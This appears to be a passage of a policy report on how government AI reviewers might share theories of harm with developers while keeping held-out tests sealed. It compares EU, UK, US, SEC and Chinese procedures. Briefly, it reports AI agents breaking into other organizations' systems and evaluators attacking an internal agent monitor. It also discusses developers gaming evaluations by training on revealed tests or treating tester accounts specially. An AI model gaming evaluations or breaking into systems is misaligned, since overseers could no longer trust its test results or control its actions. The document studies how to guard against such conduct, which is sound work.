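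Atkins defended the procedure mainly as a way to get decisions right. He said that staff "do not always get things right the first time" and that replies change the outcome in enough cases to matter, but he gave no figures. Compliance Week's *New Data Show SEC Drops 20% of Investigations Following Wells Notice* gives a figure, but it is hard to interpret. Some recipients may have corrected a mistake, while other investigations may have ended because a witness changed their story or the SEC was short of staff.

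By the time the SEC sends a Wells notice, officials may also have become attached to their theory. Two levels of senior management must approve the notice, and Ram thinks a case that has passed both is less likely to go away. He also advises lawyers to study the testimony to work out who has cooperated with the SEC and where those witnesses' accounts are weak. That is a legitimate way to prepare a defense, but it shows that evidence officials disclose for another purpose can reveal a lot about their sources, which could put the informant in the ransomware case at risk.

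Before the notice, SEC staff can be much less open. Formal investigations are non-public unless the commissioners order otherwise (eCFR). Someone involved in an investigation can ask what it is about, and staff have discretion over whether to describe its general nature and the suspected violations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

Atkins would like staff to use that discretion more. He argued that if a company believes staff have misunderstood the facts, an early conversation could save both sides time. But the company needs some idea of what staff believe before it can have that conversation. His argument is much closer to the case for telling an AI developer the theory before testing than anything in the Wells notice itself.

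### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from them, test their models and press them to make changes. The Act allows a "structured dialogue" before each of these steps.

An information request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If the answers aren't enough, or if a model might pose risks across the EU, the Commission can test the model under Article 92. It must give reasons when it requests access, and it can discuss the developer's own tests and safeguards with the developer beforehand. If testing raises a serious concern, the Commission can ask the developer under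 Article 93 to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also make binding any commitments the developer offers in a dialogue at that stage.

These articles allow officials to describe a path to harm before they test, but don't clearly require it. In the ransomware case, an official might justify access by saying only that the model could make cyberattacks easier. The developer would learn the risk area but not hear about the dozen accounts, so its engineers would have no reason to mention the fraud team.

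Developers have firmer rights once the Commission is ready to act against them. Article 94 borrows from the EU's general rules on product checks, which require authorities to give the exact grounds for a measure and usually to allow the company at least 10 working days to comment first. In an emergency, authorities can act at once and hear the company afterward. *Article 101* requires the Commission to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response before imposing a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

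The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to specify the tools, components and conditions it needs when it asks for access to a model. It can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The regulation came into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

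The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the testers do, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Engineers who know the theory about the split-account attack then still can't read the testers' prompts and train the filter on them.

Switching off logs would not work for every test. A fraud team that compares accounts presumably relies on them. If testers had those logs switched off, they could open a dozen accounts and finish the attack unnoticed, but they would have disabled the safeguard they meant to test. They would need to leave the logs on and accept that the developer might read them.

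Once the Commission has issued preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to respond. The response must be succinct and keep to length limits, which is one way to deal with the developer that replies with 600 pages. The developer can ask for the Commission's file only at this stage. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts redacted. The developer can also hire a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, named in advance, who can usually read the documents without redactions, though not the Commission's internal papers. They may not pass on what they learn. They could spot a faulty calculation, but they could catch a mistake about the fraud team only if they already knew what the team does.

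The regulation also lets the Commission act before opening formal proceedings. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and has prima facie evidence of a violation, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. A European developer could therefore lose its launch date before seeing the preliminary findings, much as Anthropic lost Fable 5 before it had a full explanation.

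The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, a Saturday. The requests followed a summer in which AI agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organizations' systems. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission named neither the recipients nor their countries, and described such requests as a step before any formal investigation.

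Some requests concerned model safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and others concerned copyright. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Companies that had talked to officials may have avoided a formal request as a result.

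Public accounts of the requests list these subjects but don't describe how harm could occur. The Commission could still follow up with a dialogue, so the requests don't show how much it will reveal before it tests a model.

### China's security assessment

In China, companies generally have to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can delay a release, so the Chinese system is closer to a compulsory pre-deployment review than anything in the United States or Europe.

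The published rules set out the risk areas and pass marks in detail. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document of February 2024, lists 31 risks in five groups. They include inciting people to overthrow the government, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. A company must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and update it regularly. The company then tests the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

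The document also guards against a model that passes by refusing everything. The company prepares one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted this approach on 1 November 2025.

Companies can prepare for all of this because they write the questions. But officials also ask the model their own questions, which the company does not see in advance. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time and that the reason was unclear. Staff asked people at other companies, guessed at the problem and adjusted the model. It passed the second time, but the process took months.

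This account illustrates what a company faces when officials hide both the questions and the reasons for failure. The staff had to reconsider 31 risks and a bank of 2,000 questions. If officials had told them that the model revealed private information, they could have started with a few dozen questions, and the officials could still have kept their own questions secret. We cannot tell from one anonymous account how often this happens or whether it still does under the 2025 standard.

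A company that has to guess may make its model refuse anything close to a sensitive subject. The 5% limit on wrongly refused questions discourages this, but the company chooses those questions too. Much of the list concerns political speech, and officials may prefer companies to be too cautious about that. The Chinese system is therefore a poor guide to how officials should explain a concern about ransomware, though publishing the pass marks while keeping the questions secret would work for both political speech and ransomware.

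### Before the tests or before the decision

The table compares what officials in each system must disclose before they gather facts with what they must disclose before they decide against a company.

| Procedure | Before gathering facts | Before an adverse decision | Usual time to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU merger control | Nothing about the theory; early meetings are optional | Full objections, the evidence and any economic model used | About two weeks |
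| UK merger control | Nothing about the theory | Issues letter, then an interim report | Days for the letter, weeks for the report |
| US merger control | Nothing about the theory | No formal statement before a lawsuit | None set |
| SEC enforcement | Nothing; staff may describe the general nature if asked | Likely charges and main evidence, as a matter of policy | Four weeks |
| EU AI Act | The purpose of an information request and the reasons for testing | Grounds for a measure; preliminary findings before a fine | At least 10 working days for a measure, 21 days for a fine |
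| China's AI assessment | Published risks and pass marks | Little, by one company's account | None known |

The duties in the third column offer little support for requiring reviewers to describe the split-account attack on the first day. Those duties exist mainly so that a company can defend itself, and before the fact-finding there is no decision to defend against. In many investigations, officials also worry that a suspect who hears the theory too soon will destroy documents or agree on a story with witnesses.

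The optional practices in the second column offer more support. European merger officials, SEC staff and the AI Office can talk to a company early, and Atkins expects this to save time. Officials presumably would not keep offering these conversations if they never learned anything from them. But none of these authorities has published a comparison of cases with and without an early conversation, and each can decline to talk early with a company it distrusts.

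Merger and securities officials also run less risk when they disclose a theory, because most of their evidence is about the past. A Wells notice does not change what an executive wrote in a 2023 email. A supermarket that learns the CMA is worried about competition in one town can dispute the boundaries of the local market or offer to sell a shop, but it cannot change last year's sales figures. An AI developer that hears the theory before testing can change the evidence by changing the model, the filter or the fraud team's instructions.

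An AI reviewer can put itself in the merger official's position by testing a fixed version of the model before disclosing its theory of harm. The developer can then dispute the results but not alter them. Europe's strict disclosure duties mostly work this way, so they support sharing interim findings more than sharing the path to harm at the start. The drawback is misdirected testing that an early conversation could have prevented.

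Even the duties to disclose late in a case do not cover the voluntary American reviews, because these reviews do not end in a formal decision. An official's advice to delay a model may cost the developer as much as a European fine, yet the executive order does not require the official to show the developer a provisional case. The government did make a formal decision against Anthropic in June 2026, but it used export controls, which it could impose without prior notice.

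### Two stages in 30 days

A reviewer could describe the theory before testing and also show the developer the findings before deciding. But American reviewers have 30 days, which is too little time for both steps with the reply periods that other authorities use. The EU's 21 days for answering preliminary findings would leave nine days for everything else, and the SEC's four weeks would leave two days. Even two rounds at the shorter European minimum of 10 working days would take 28 calendar days, leaving two for testing.

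But those periods suit companies that have to answer a long legal document with a large fine or a merger at stake. The ransomware theory fits on a page. If the developer had three days to comment on it at the start and four days to comment on the findings at the end, the testers would still have 23 days. If they changed the theory or the test method halfway through, as the Commission's economists did, another three days for comments would leave them 20.

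The short version of the first stage is better at correcting mistakes about what the developer already knows than at producing new evidence. In three days, an engineer can report that the fraud team compares accounts, but a developer that has never tried a split-account attack on its own safeguards doesn't have time to run one.

Merger authorities have dealt with short deadlines by starting talks before the official review period starts. In Brussels and London, companies commonly spend weeks or months discussing a deal with officials before they formally notify it. This gives everyone time to correct mistakes, but it makes the official deadline a poor guide to how long the review takes. Merging companies accept this because they cannot close the deal without clearance. An American AI developer can release its model without the review, so it may leave if the early talks drag on.

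A reviewer who has time for only one exchange must choose between an early conversation and showing the developer the evidence before a decision. If the review produces only non-binding advice, the early conversation is probably more useful, because a mistaken finding does limited damage and the reviewer badly needs the developer's facts. If officials can keep the model off the market, the developer has a much stronger claim to see the evidence before they block it.

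## Ways to share the theory and keep the test independent

Two short exchanges with the developer would fit into a 30-day review, but the developer could still use the first to prepare for the tests, and the reviewers could accept its arguments too easily. One remedy is to split the reviewers into a contact team, which talks to the developer, and a test team, which writes the tests, runs the decisive ones and does not meet with the developer.

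The illustrative schedule below applies this to the hypothetical flaw-finding model, whose reviewers fear that a ransomware gang will split an attack across a dozen accounts. The schedule is not an existing standard, and its numbers are invented. The test team writes 400 tests before the review starts. Each test is a split-account attack on a different small program, and the model fails the test if the testers get a working exploit.

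| Days | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The contact team asks the developer's staff open questions |
| 3 | The developer writes its own account of the risks |
| 4 | Both teams seal their records, and the test team divides the tests at random |
| 5–7 | The contact team runs one half of the tests on a fixed copy of the model |
| 8 | The contact team discloses the risk area, the path to harm, the threshold and that half of the tests |
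| 9–11 | The developer replies in writing |
| 9–18 | The contact team checks the reply while the developer makes repairs |
| 19–23 | The test team runs both halves on the repaired model |
| 24–27 | The developer comments on the findings |
| 28–30 | The reviewers decide and give their reasons |
| After release | The agency publishes the record of its contacts with the developer |

### From open questions to the sealed record

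The open questions come first because a developer that has heard one concern may discuss nothing else. Open questions don't work if a lawyer answers for everyone, so the contact team should ask to speak to the engineers, the red team and the staff who handle accounts.

On day 3, before hearing the regulator's theory, the developer writes two pages on the kinds of misuse it considers most likely, what it has tested and how many trials it ran. The reviewers can compare this with what the developer claims after it hears the theory. A cautious developer may list twenty risks to avoid being accused of omitting one. Asking it to pick the worst three would help, though it could still leave out the one it finds most embarrassing.

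On day 4 the contact team seals a record of its theory, the evidence that would refute it, and the threshold for advising against general release. In this case, the reviewers will advise against it if more than 10% of the held-out tests produce a working exploit. The test team seals its 400 tests in a separate file that the contact team cannot open, so the contact team cannot leak them.

Officials can seal a file without handing it over by computing a hash, a short string of characters derived from the whole file, and giving the string to the developer. Changing even one comma in the file would change the string, so anyone who later sees the file can check that nobody has rewritten it. Officials should add a page of random characters to the file before computing the hash. Otherwise an engineer could guess the contents of a short file, compute the hash of each guess and see which one matched.

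The sealed record makes it harder for reviewers to move the threshold after seeing the results, or to forget a theory the developer talked them out of. A vague record is useless, because almost any result is compatible with "serious cyber risk". The record can also contain mistakes, so reviewers need to be able to add dated corrections without erasing the original. If they also seal a first version before day 1, a later reader can see what reviewers changed in response to the developer's answers.

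The test team then divides the tests at random into two halves of 200. Over the next three days, the contact team runs one half on a fixed copy of the model, which fails 60 of the 200 tests, or 30%. This baseline is needed to measure how much the later repairs achieve. The developer may log the prompts, but it will receive these tests on day 8 anyway. The other half stays off the developer's servers until day 19.

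### From disclosure to the decision

The disclosure on day 8 lets the developer correct mistakes and start repairs while there is still time. The revealed tests show its engineers what counts as a failure. The contact team also tells the developer that the testers will try other paths to harm. This step fails if the description leaks, or if the engineers drop more important work to deal with the government's concern.

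The developer has three days to reply in no more than ten pages, which protects the reviewers from overload. It lists each factual claim separately, with the evidence for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for private auditors, who would give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting them unduly influence the conclusions. Factual corrections can be hard to separate from arguments about the conclusions. The contact team can check a factual claim such as "our staff compare accounts every day", but "no real gang would have the patience for this" is an argument, even though it may be a good one.

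The contact team gives the test team a written note of the facts it has confirmed, but leaves out the arguments it has heard. The test team therefore learns how the fraud team works without hearing an engineer argue that the theory is naive. The note goes into the record because the contact team may pass on doubtful claims as facts if those arguments have persuaded it.

On day 18 the developer stops changing the model and its safeguards. The test team then runs the 200 held-out tests and repeats the 200 revealed ones, mixing the two sets so that a change in the developer's vigilance during the week affects both equally. It uses separate accounts for each set, because an engineer who recognized a revealed test could conclude that the account belonged to a tester and watch everything else it did.

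This step has a weakness: an unreleased model has no ordinary customers. Every outside account belongs to a tester or a trusted partner, so the fraud team does not have to pick out a gang from millions of users. The developer can also easily apply stricter rules to testers, much as Volkswagen's software tightened emissions controls when it detected a laboratory test. The test team could hide some of its accounts among the partners' accounts. It could also open ordinary accounts in the first week after release and repeat 50 of the tests. If the model failed many more of them than before, the earlier result was misleading, but by then the gang would have access too.

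The developer sees the findings on day 24 and has four days to comment. It should also be told if the test team has changed its method, for example by making 20 attempts per program instead of one. The UPS ruling requires this kind of disclosure in European merger cases. In the final three days, the reviewers write down their decision, how the results compare with the sealed threshold, and why they accepted or rejected each of the developer's main points. If they dropped the theory, they name the evidence that refuted it. Having to give written reasons makes it harder to drop a theory just because the meetings had become awkward, but officials can defeat the purpose by using stock phrases.

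After release, the agency publishes a list of its contacts with the developer, including dates, participants and subjects. Gaps in the FDA's records made its dealings with Biogen much harder to judge. Staff who know the list will be published may move their conversations to private phones. Senior officials may also stop publication, as happened with CAISI's reports. The Wall Street Journal named Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave that instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

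### Comparing revealed and held-out tests

Say that after the repairs the model fails 10 of the 200 revealed tests and 40 of the 200 held-out ones. The failure rates are 5% and 20%, a gap of 15 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.032,

or about 3 points. The gap is almost five times as large. If seeing the tests had made no difference, a random division would produce a gap this wide less than once in 10,000 reviews. A reasonable range for the true gap is 9 to 21 points.

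The developer's changes therefore worked much better on the tests it had seen. The model would be well under the 10% threshold on those tests alone, but it was at twice the threshold on the held-out tests.

After the repairs, failures on the revealed tests fell by 25 points, from 30% to 5%. Nobody ran the held-out tests before the repairs, but because the tests were divided at random, the model would have failed about 30% of those too. Compared with that baseline, failures in the first run of the held-out tests were down about 10 points, give or take 4, so roughly two-fifths of the improvement carried over to attacks the engineers had not seen.

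The division into disclosed and held-out tests has to be random. If the test team had disclosed the 200 tests it thought clearest, those might also have been the easiest to block, and a gap between the disclosed and held-out results would appear even if the developer had done nothing improper. Testers who write new questions after the developer has seen the old ones face the same problem, because they have to show that the new questions are no harder. With a random division, the two halves differ only by chance, and the standard error shows how large that difference is likely to be. The division also has to happen before disclosure, or the developer could suspect that the reviewers had chosen the held-out tests to make it look bad.

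The gap doesn't show that anyone cheated. An engineer who had ten days and trained the filter on the 200 examples in good faith could produce the same numbers as one who only wanted to pass. Reviewers have to examine the repair itself to tell which happened. The difference may not matter for the decision, because the hospitals are equally exposed either way.

The lack of a gap does not show that the model is safe either. If it failed 40 tests in each half, the repairs would have worked equally well on both but not well enough. The comparison also would not detect a developer that deals thoroughly with split accounts but neglects everything else, because both halves test the same path. The test team needs a smaller set of tests on an undisclosed path, such as stolen logins, to detect this. Those tests also give the developer a reason to keep working on dangers nobody has named, which Lazear's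 result suggests it might otherwise neglect.

The method needs a large pool. With 20 tests in each half, the same failure rates would be 1 in 20 and 4 in 20, and the standard error would be 10 points, so the gap could easily be luck. Writing 400 different programs is expensive, and testers may be tempted to write 40 and make ten variations of each. They would then have to keep all the variations of a program in the same half. Otherwise the developer would have seen a near copy of almost every held-out test, and the gap could disappear without the model being any safer. Tests on the same program also tend to give the same result, so these 400 tests would provide less information than 400 unrelated ones. With a correlation of 0.3 between tests on the same program, the standard error would roughly double, to 6 points. A gap of 15 points would still be suspicious but far from conclusive.

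### Simpler alternatives

The table applies the same failure rates to simpler approaches. It assumes that the developer makes the same partial repair in response to any tests it sees.

| Approach | Failure rate the reviewers report | Failure rate on unseen attacks after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Full secrecy | 30% | 30%, unless time remains for repairs |
| Full disclosure, including all the tests | 5% | 20% |
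| Disclosure after first results, then the same tests again | 5% | 20% |
| Disclosure after first results, then fresh tests | 20% | 20% |
| The 30-day schedule | 20% | 20% |

Full secrecy keeps the test independent, but the test will measure the wrong thing if the reviewers have misunderstood the safeguards. Secrecy also leaves the developer little time to act on the result. It costs the least because one team can do everything. It suits a path to harm that officials cannot safely describe, or a developer they have good reason to distrust.

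Full disclosure leads to the same repairs as the 30-day schedule, but reviewers end up believing the model is four times as safe as it is. Full disclosure could still be useful when a review is meant only to help the developer and no decision depends on the score.

Disclosing the theory after the first results works nearly as well as the full schedule if the reviewers have fresh tests ready. They can measure the model before the developer prepares for the tests, then give the developer a concrete problem to fix. But they spend the first stage working from a theory the developer hasn't corrected. If they learn only on day 12 that the filter already compares accounts, they have lost more than a third of the review. That drawback is worth accepting for a concern like the toxin, where naming the concern reveals the test.

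Regulators could also appoint a second reviewer who isn't told the theory and decides independently which risks to examine. If this reviewer also identifies split accounts as a risk, the concern is less likely to be one team's obsession. If the reviewer finds that stolen logins are an easier way in, the test team has missed something. But the reviewer may spend 30 days on paths that a short conversation would have ruled out. And if the reviewer doesn't mention split accounts, that is only weak evidence against the concern, because the reviewer may never have tried them.

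### The United States, Britain and the order of testing

A second government is an obvious candidate for the uninformed reviewer. UK AISI has its own specialists and superiors and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. It is independent of the American officials whose theory it would check, except that it needs access to American models.

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. It cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, and the administration official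 called it "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". But UK AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. That could be consistent with the American policy if an American agency had tested Astra earlier.

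On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. When Bloomberg asked him how long this would last, he said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome," according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

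The administration's stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got the models. It did not claim that British testing was bad or that the order of testing would affect the results, but the order does matter for a second opinion. If the Americans test first and the developer makes repairs before the British start, the two agencies will have tested different models. If the British then find no weakness, nobody could tell whether the repair worked or the British result contradicts the American one. The British will also find less if they get only the last five days before release.

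In principle, a simple solution to both problems is to give both agencies the same fixed copy on the same day and have them exchange nothing until each has sealed its results. That would be unusual for allies, and the British government stresses how closely UK AISI works with its American counterparts. This cooperation is normally an advantage, but a reviewer who has heard the American theory, even informally, is no longer uninformed.

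The episode also means that an American agency cannot count on a British second opinion that the White House can block. The arrangement would be more reliable if a law gave the second reviewer access, or if the developer had promised access by contract before training the model.

### Who could hold the sealed tests

Whoever holds the tests needs to keep them secret from the developer and the contact team, understand them well enough to run them, and stay independent of people who want a particular result. A separate government team, outside auditors, and evaluators embedded in the company each meet some of these needs.

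A government team can work with classified material. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants mandatory reviews, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Khan (2026) adds in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there are only about five leading developers, so the government could do the assessments itself instead of building a private industry for them. But keeping the contact team and the test team apart achieves little if both report to an official who wants the model released quickly.

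A different department would be safer. One Senate bill would create an evaluation program in the Energy Department, according to the text on Congress.wiki. A state could also help. New York has started a testing program at Binghamton University, and more than 80 scientists will contribute to it. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the program can study only what companies disclose publicly, so at present its scientists could write tests for unreleased models but not run them.

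Outside auditors face less political pressure but are more exposed to the developer's financial influence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want auditors to choose their own criteria and protect them against gaming, as a holder of sealed tests would.

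Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which is the best that current practice reaches, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor holding the 200 sealed tests today could therefore show that the model it was given fails 20% of them, but might have to take the developer's word that customers will get the same model and filter. Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. If the developer changed the filter a week after release, the finding of a 20% failure rate would lapse.

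*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the two attempts so far to embed evaluators in a company. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

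Neither was a pre-deployment review, and Charnock and colleagues are mainly concerned with how companies use AI internally. But the access they propose would solve several problems in the 30-day schedule. An evaluator who can read the developer's code could check whether the repair links accounts in general or only detects the 200 revealed tests, and whether engineers had marked the testers' accounts for special treatment. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators see anything they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. They also list unannounced visits as an option.

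The same access makes embedded evaluators a poor choice to hold the sealed tests. Anthropic plans to give them desks, badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer could read any tests stored on a laptop it administers. The evaluators may also come to share the engineers' outlook.

It would make more sense for evaluators inside the company to check the facts in the developer's reply and inspect the repair, while a government team or an outside auditor keeps the tests. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavorable findings, and the evaluators would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. The same rule would suit the published record of contacts.

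### Mandatory reviews and their deadlines

A developer in the voluntary American system can leave if it dislikes the sealed record or the separate team. Several proposals would remove that choice, but none had become federal law by late November 2026 (Tam, *United States*).

In June, OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block the model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules that included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc (2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

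Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would go further. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. The developer would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. Here too, the developer could release the model if the government failed to finish in time. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. On 30 November Amodei proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

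Deadlines protect developers from reviews that never end. Khan objects that automatic release when the deadline passes makes the requirement weakest when the agency is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Automatic release would also give developers a reason to reply slowly. A developer that takes ten days to reply instead of three uses up a week of possible testing time, and it benefits if the review runs out of time. The reviewers could prevent this by pausing the deadline when a reply is late. They would then need a matching rule for their own delays, because otherwise they could keep pausing the deadline by asking more questions.

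A 30-day extension would be most useful after a result like 5% and 20%. The developer could make a broader repair, and the testers could check it if they had a third batch of tests. Reusing the 200 held-out tests would be a mistake, because the developer might have found them in its logs by then.

The schedule needs more people than an ordinary review. If four people work on the contact team for the 21 working days in the period, six people run tests for five days, and each of the 400 tests takes half a day to write, the review takes 84 + 30 + 200 = 314 days of work, almost two-thirds of it spent writing tests. Ten such reviews a year would need about 14 full-time staff. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would take more than $4 million of CAISI's $10 million budget, and the tests would cover only cyberattacks.

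Congress could easily afford this. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Khan thinks finding the specialists will be harder, because they can earn far more at the companies they would be testing. She expects the agency to hire people from those companies and wants rules on recusal and waiting periods. If these hires worked on the test team, they would at least not meet their former colleagues every week.

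An agency with only three cyber specialists can still keep the most important part of the arrangement by having one of them write the tests, stay out of the meetings and run the tests at the end. With 50 tests in each half, the difference between failure rates of 5% and 20% would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the agency could still notice the 15-point gap.

### When the threat is urgent

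Sometimes reviewers can't wait 30 days. In the first run, the contact team might discover that the model writes exploits far better than anyone expected, while the police learn that a gang has stolen a partner's login and is already using it. The reviewers should then ask for a temporary limit first, such as suspending the partners' access, and explain why the same day. One page describing how the harm could happen and what measure they want is enough. The developer can act on it within hours and can tell them if the measure wouldn't remove the danger, for instance because the gang has two logins.

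The developer doesn't need the tests to close an account, so they can stay sealed. The reviewers can also take a few minutes to seal a short record of their reasons, so that Congress or a court can later check whether they had the evidence when they acted. The written reply and the held-out tests come after the limit is in place.

A temporary limit is also much less disruptive before release than after, as the contrast between GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 suggests. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the GPT-5.6 case as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

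Officials may be tempted to call every concern urgent. To discourage this, a limit could lapse after seven days unless the reviewers had given the developer their theory in writing and started testing it. The agency could also publish the number of such limits each year.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would have a federal judge decide whether to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that registered outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only that department could ask the judge to stop the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

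Officials would have to explain their theory of harm to the judge, and presumably to the developer, before they could block anything. But the bar is high. An attack that shut down the records of a few rural hospitals for two weeks might not reach either figure, so the reviewers would still need the developer to agree to a temporary limit for the ransomware theory.
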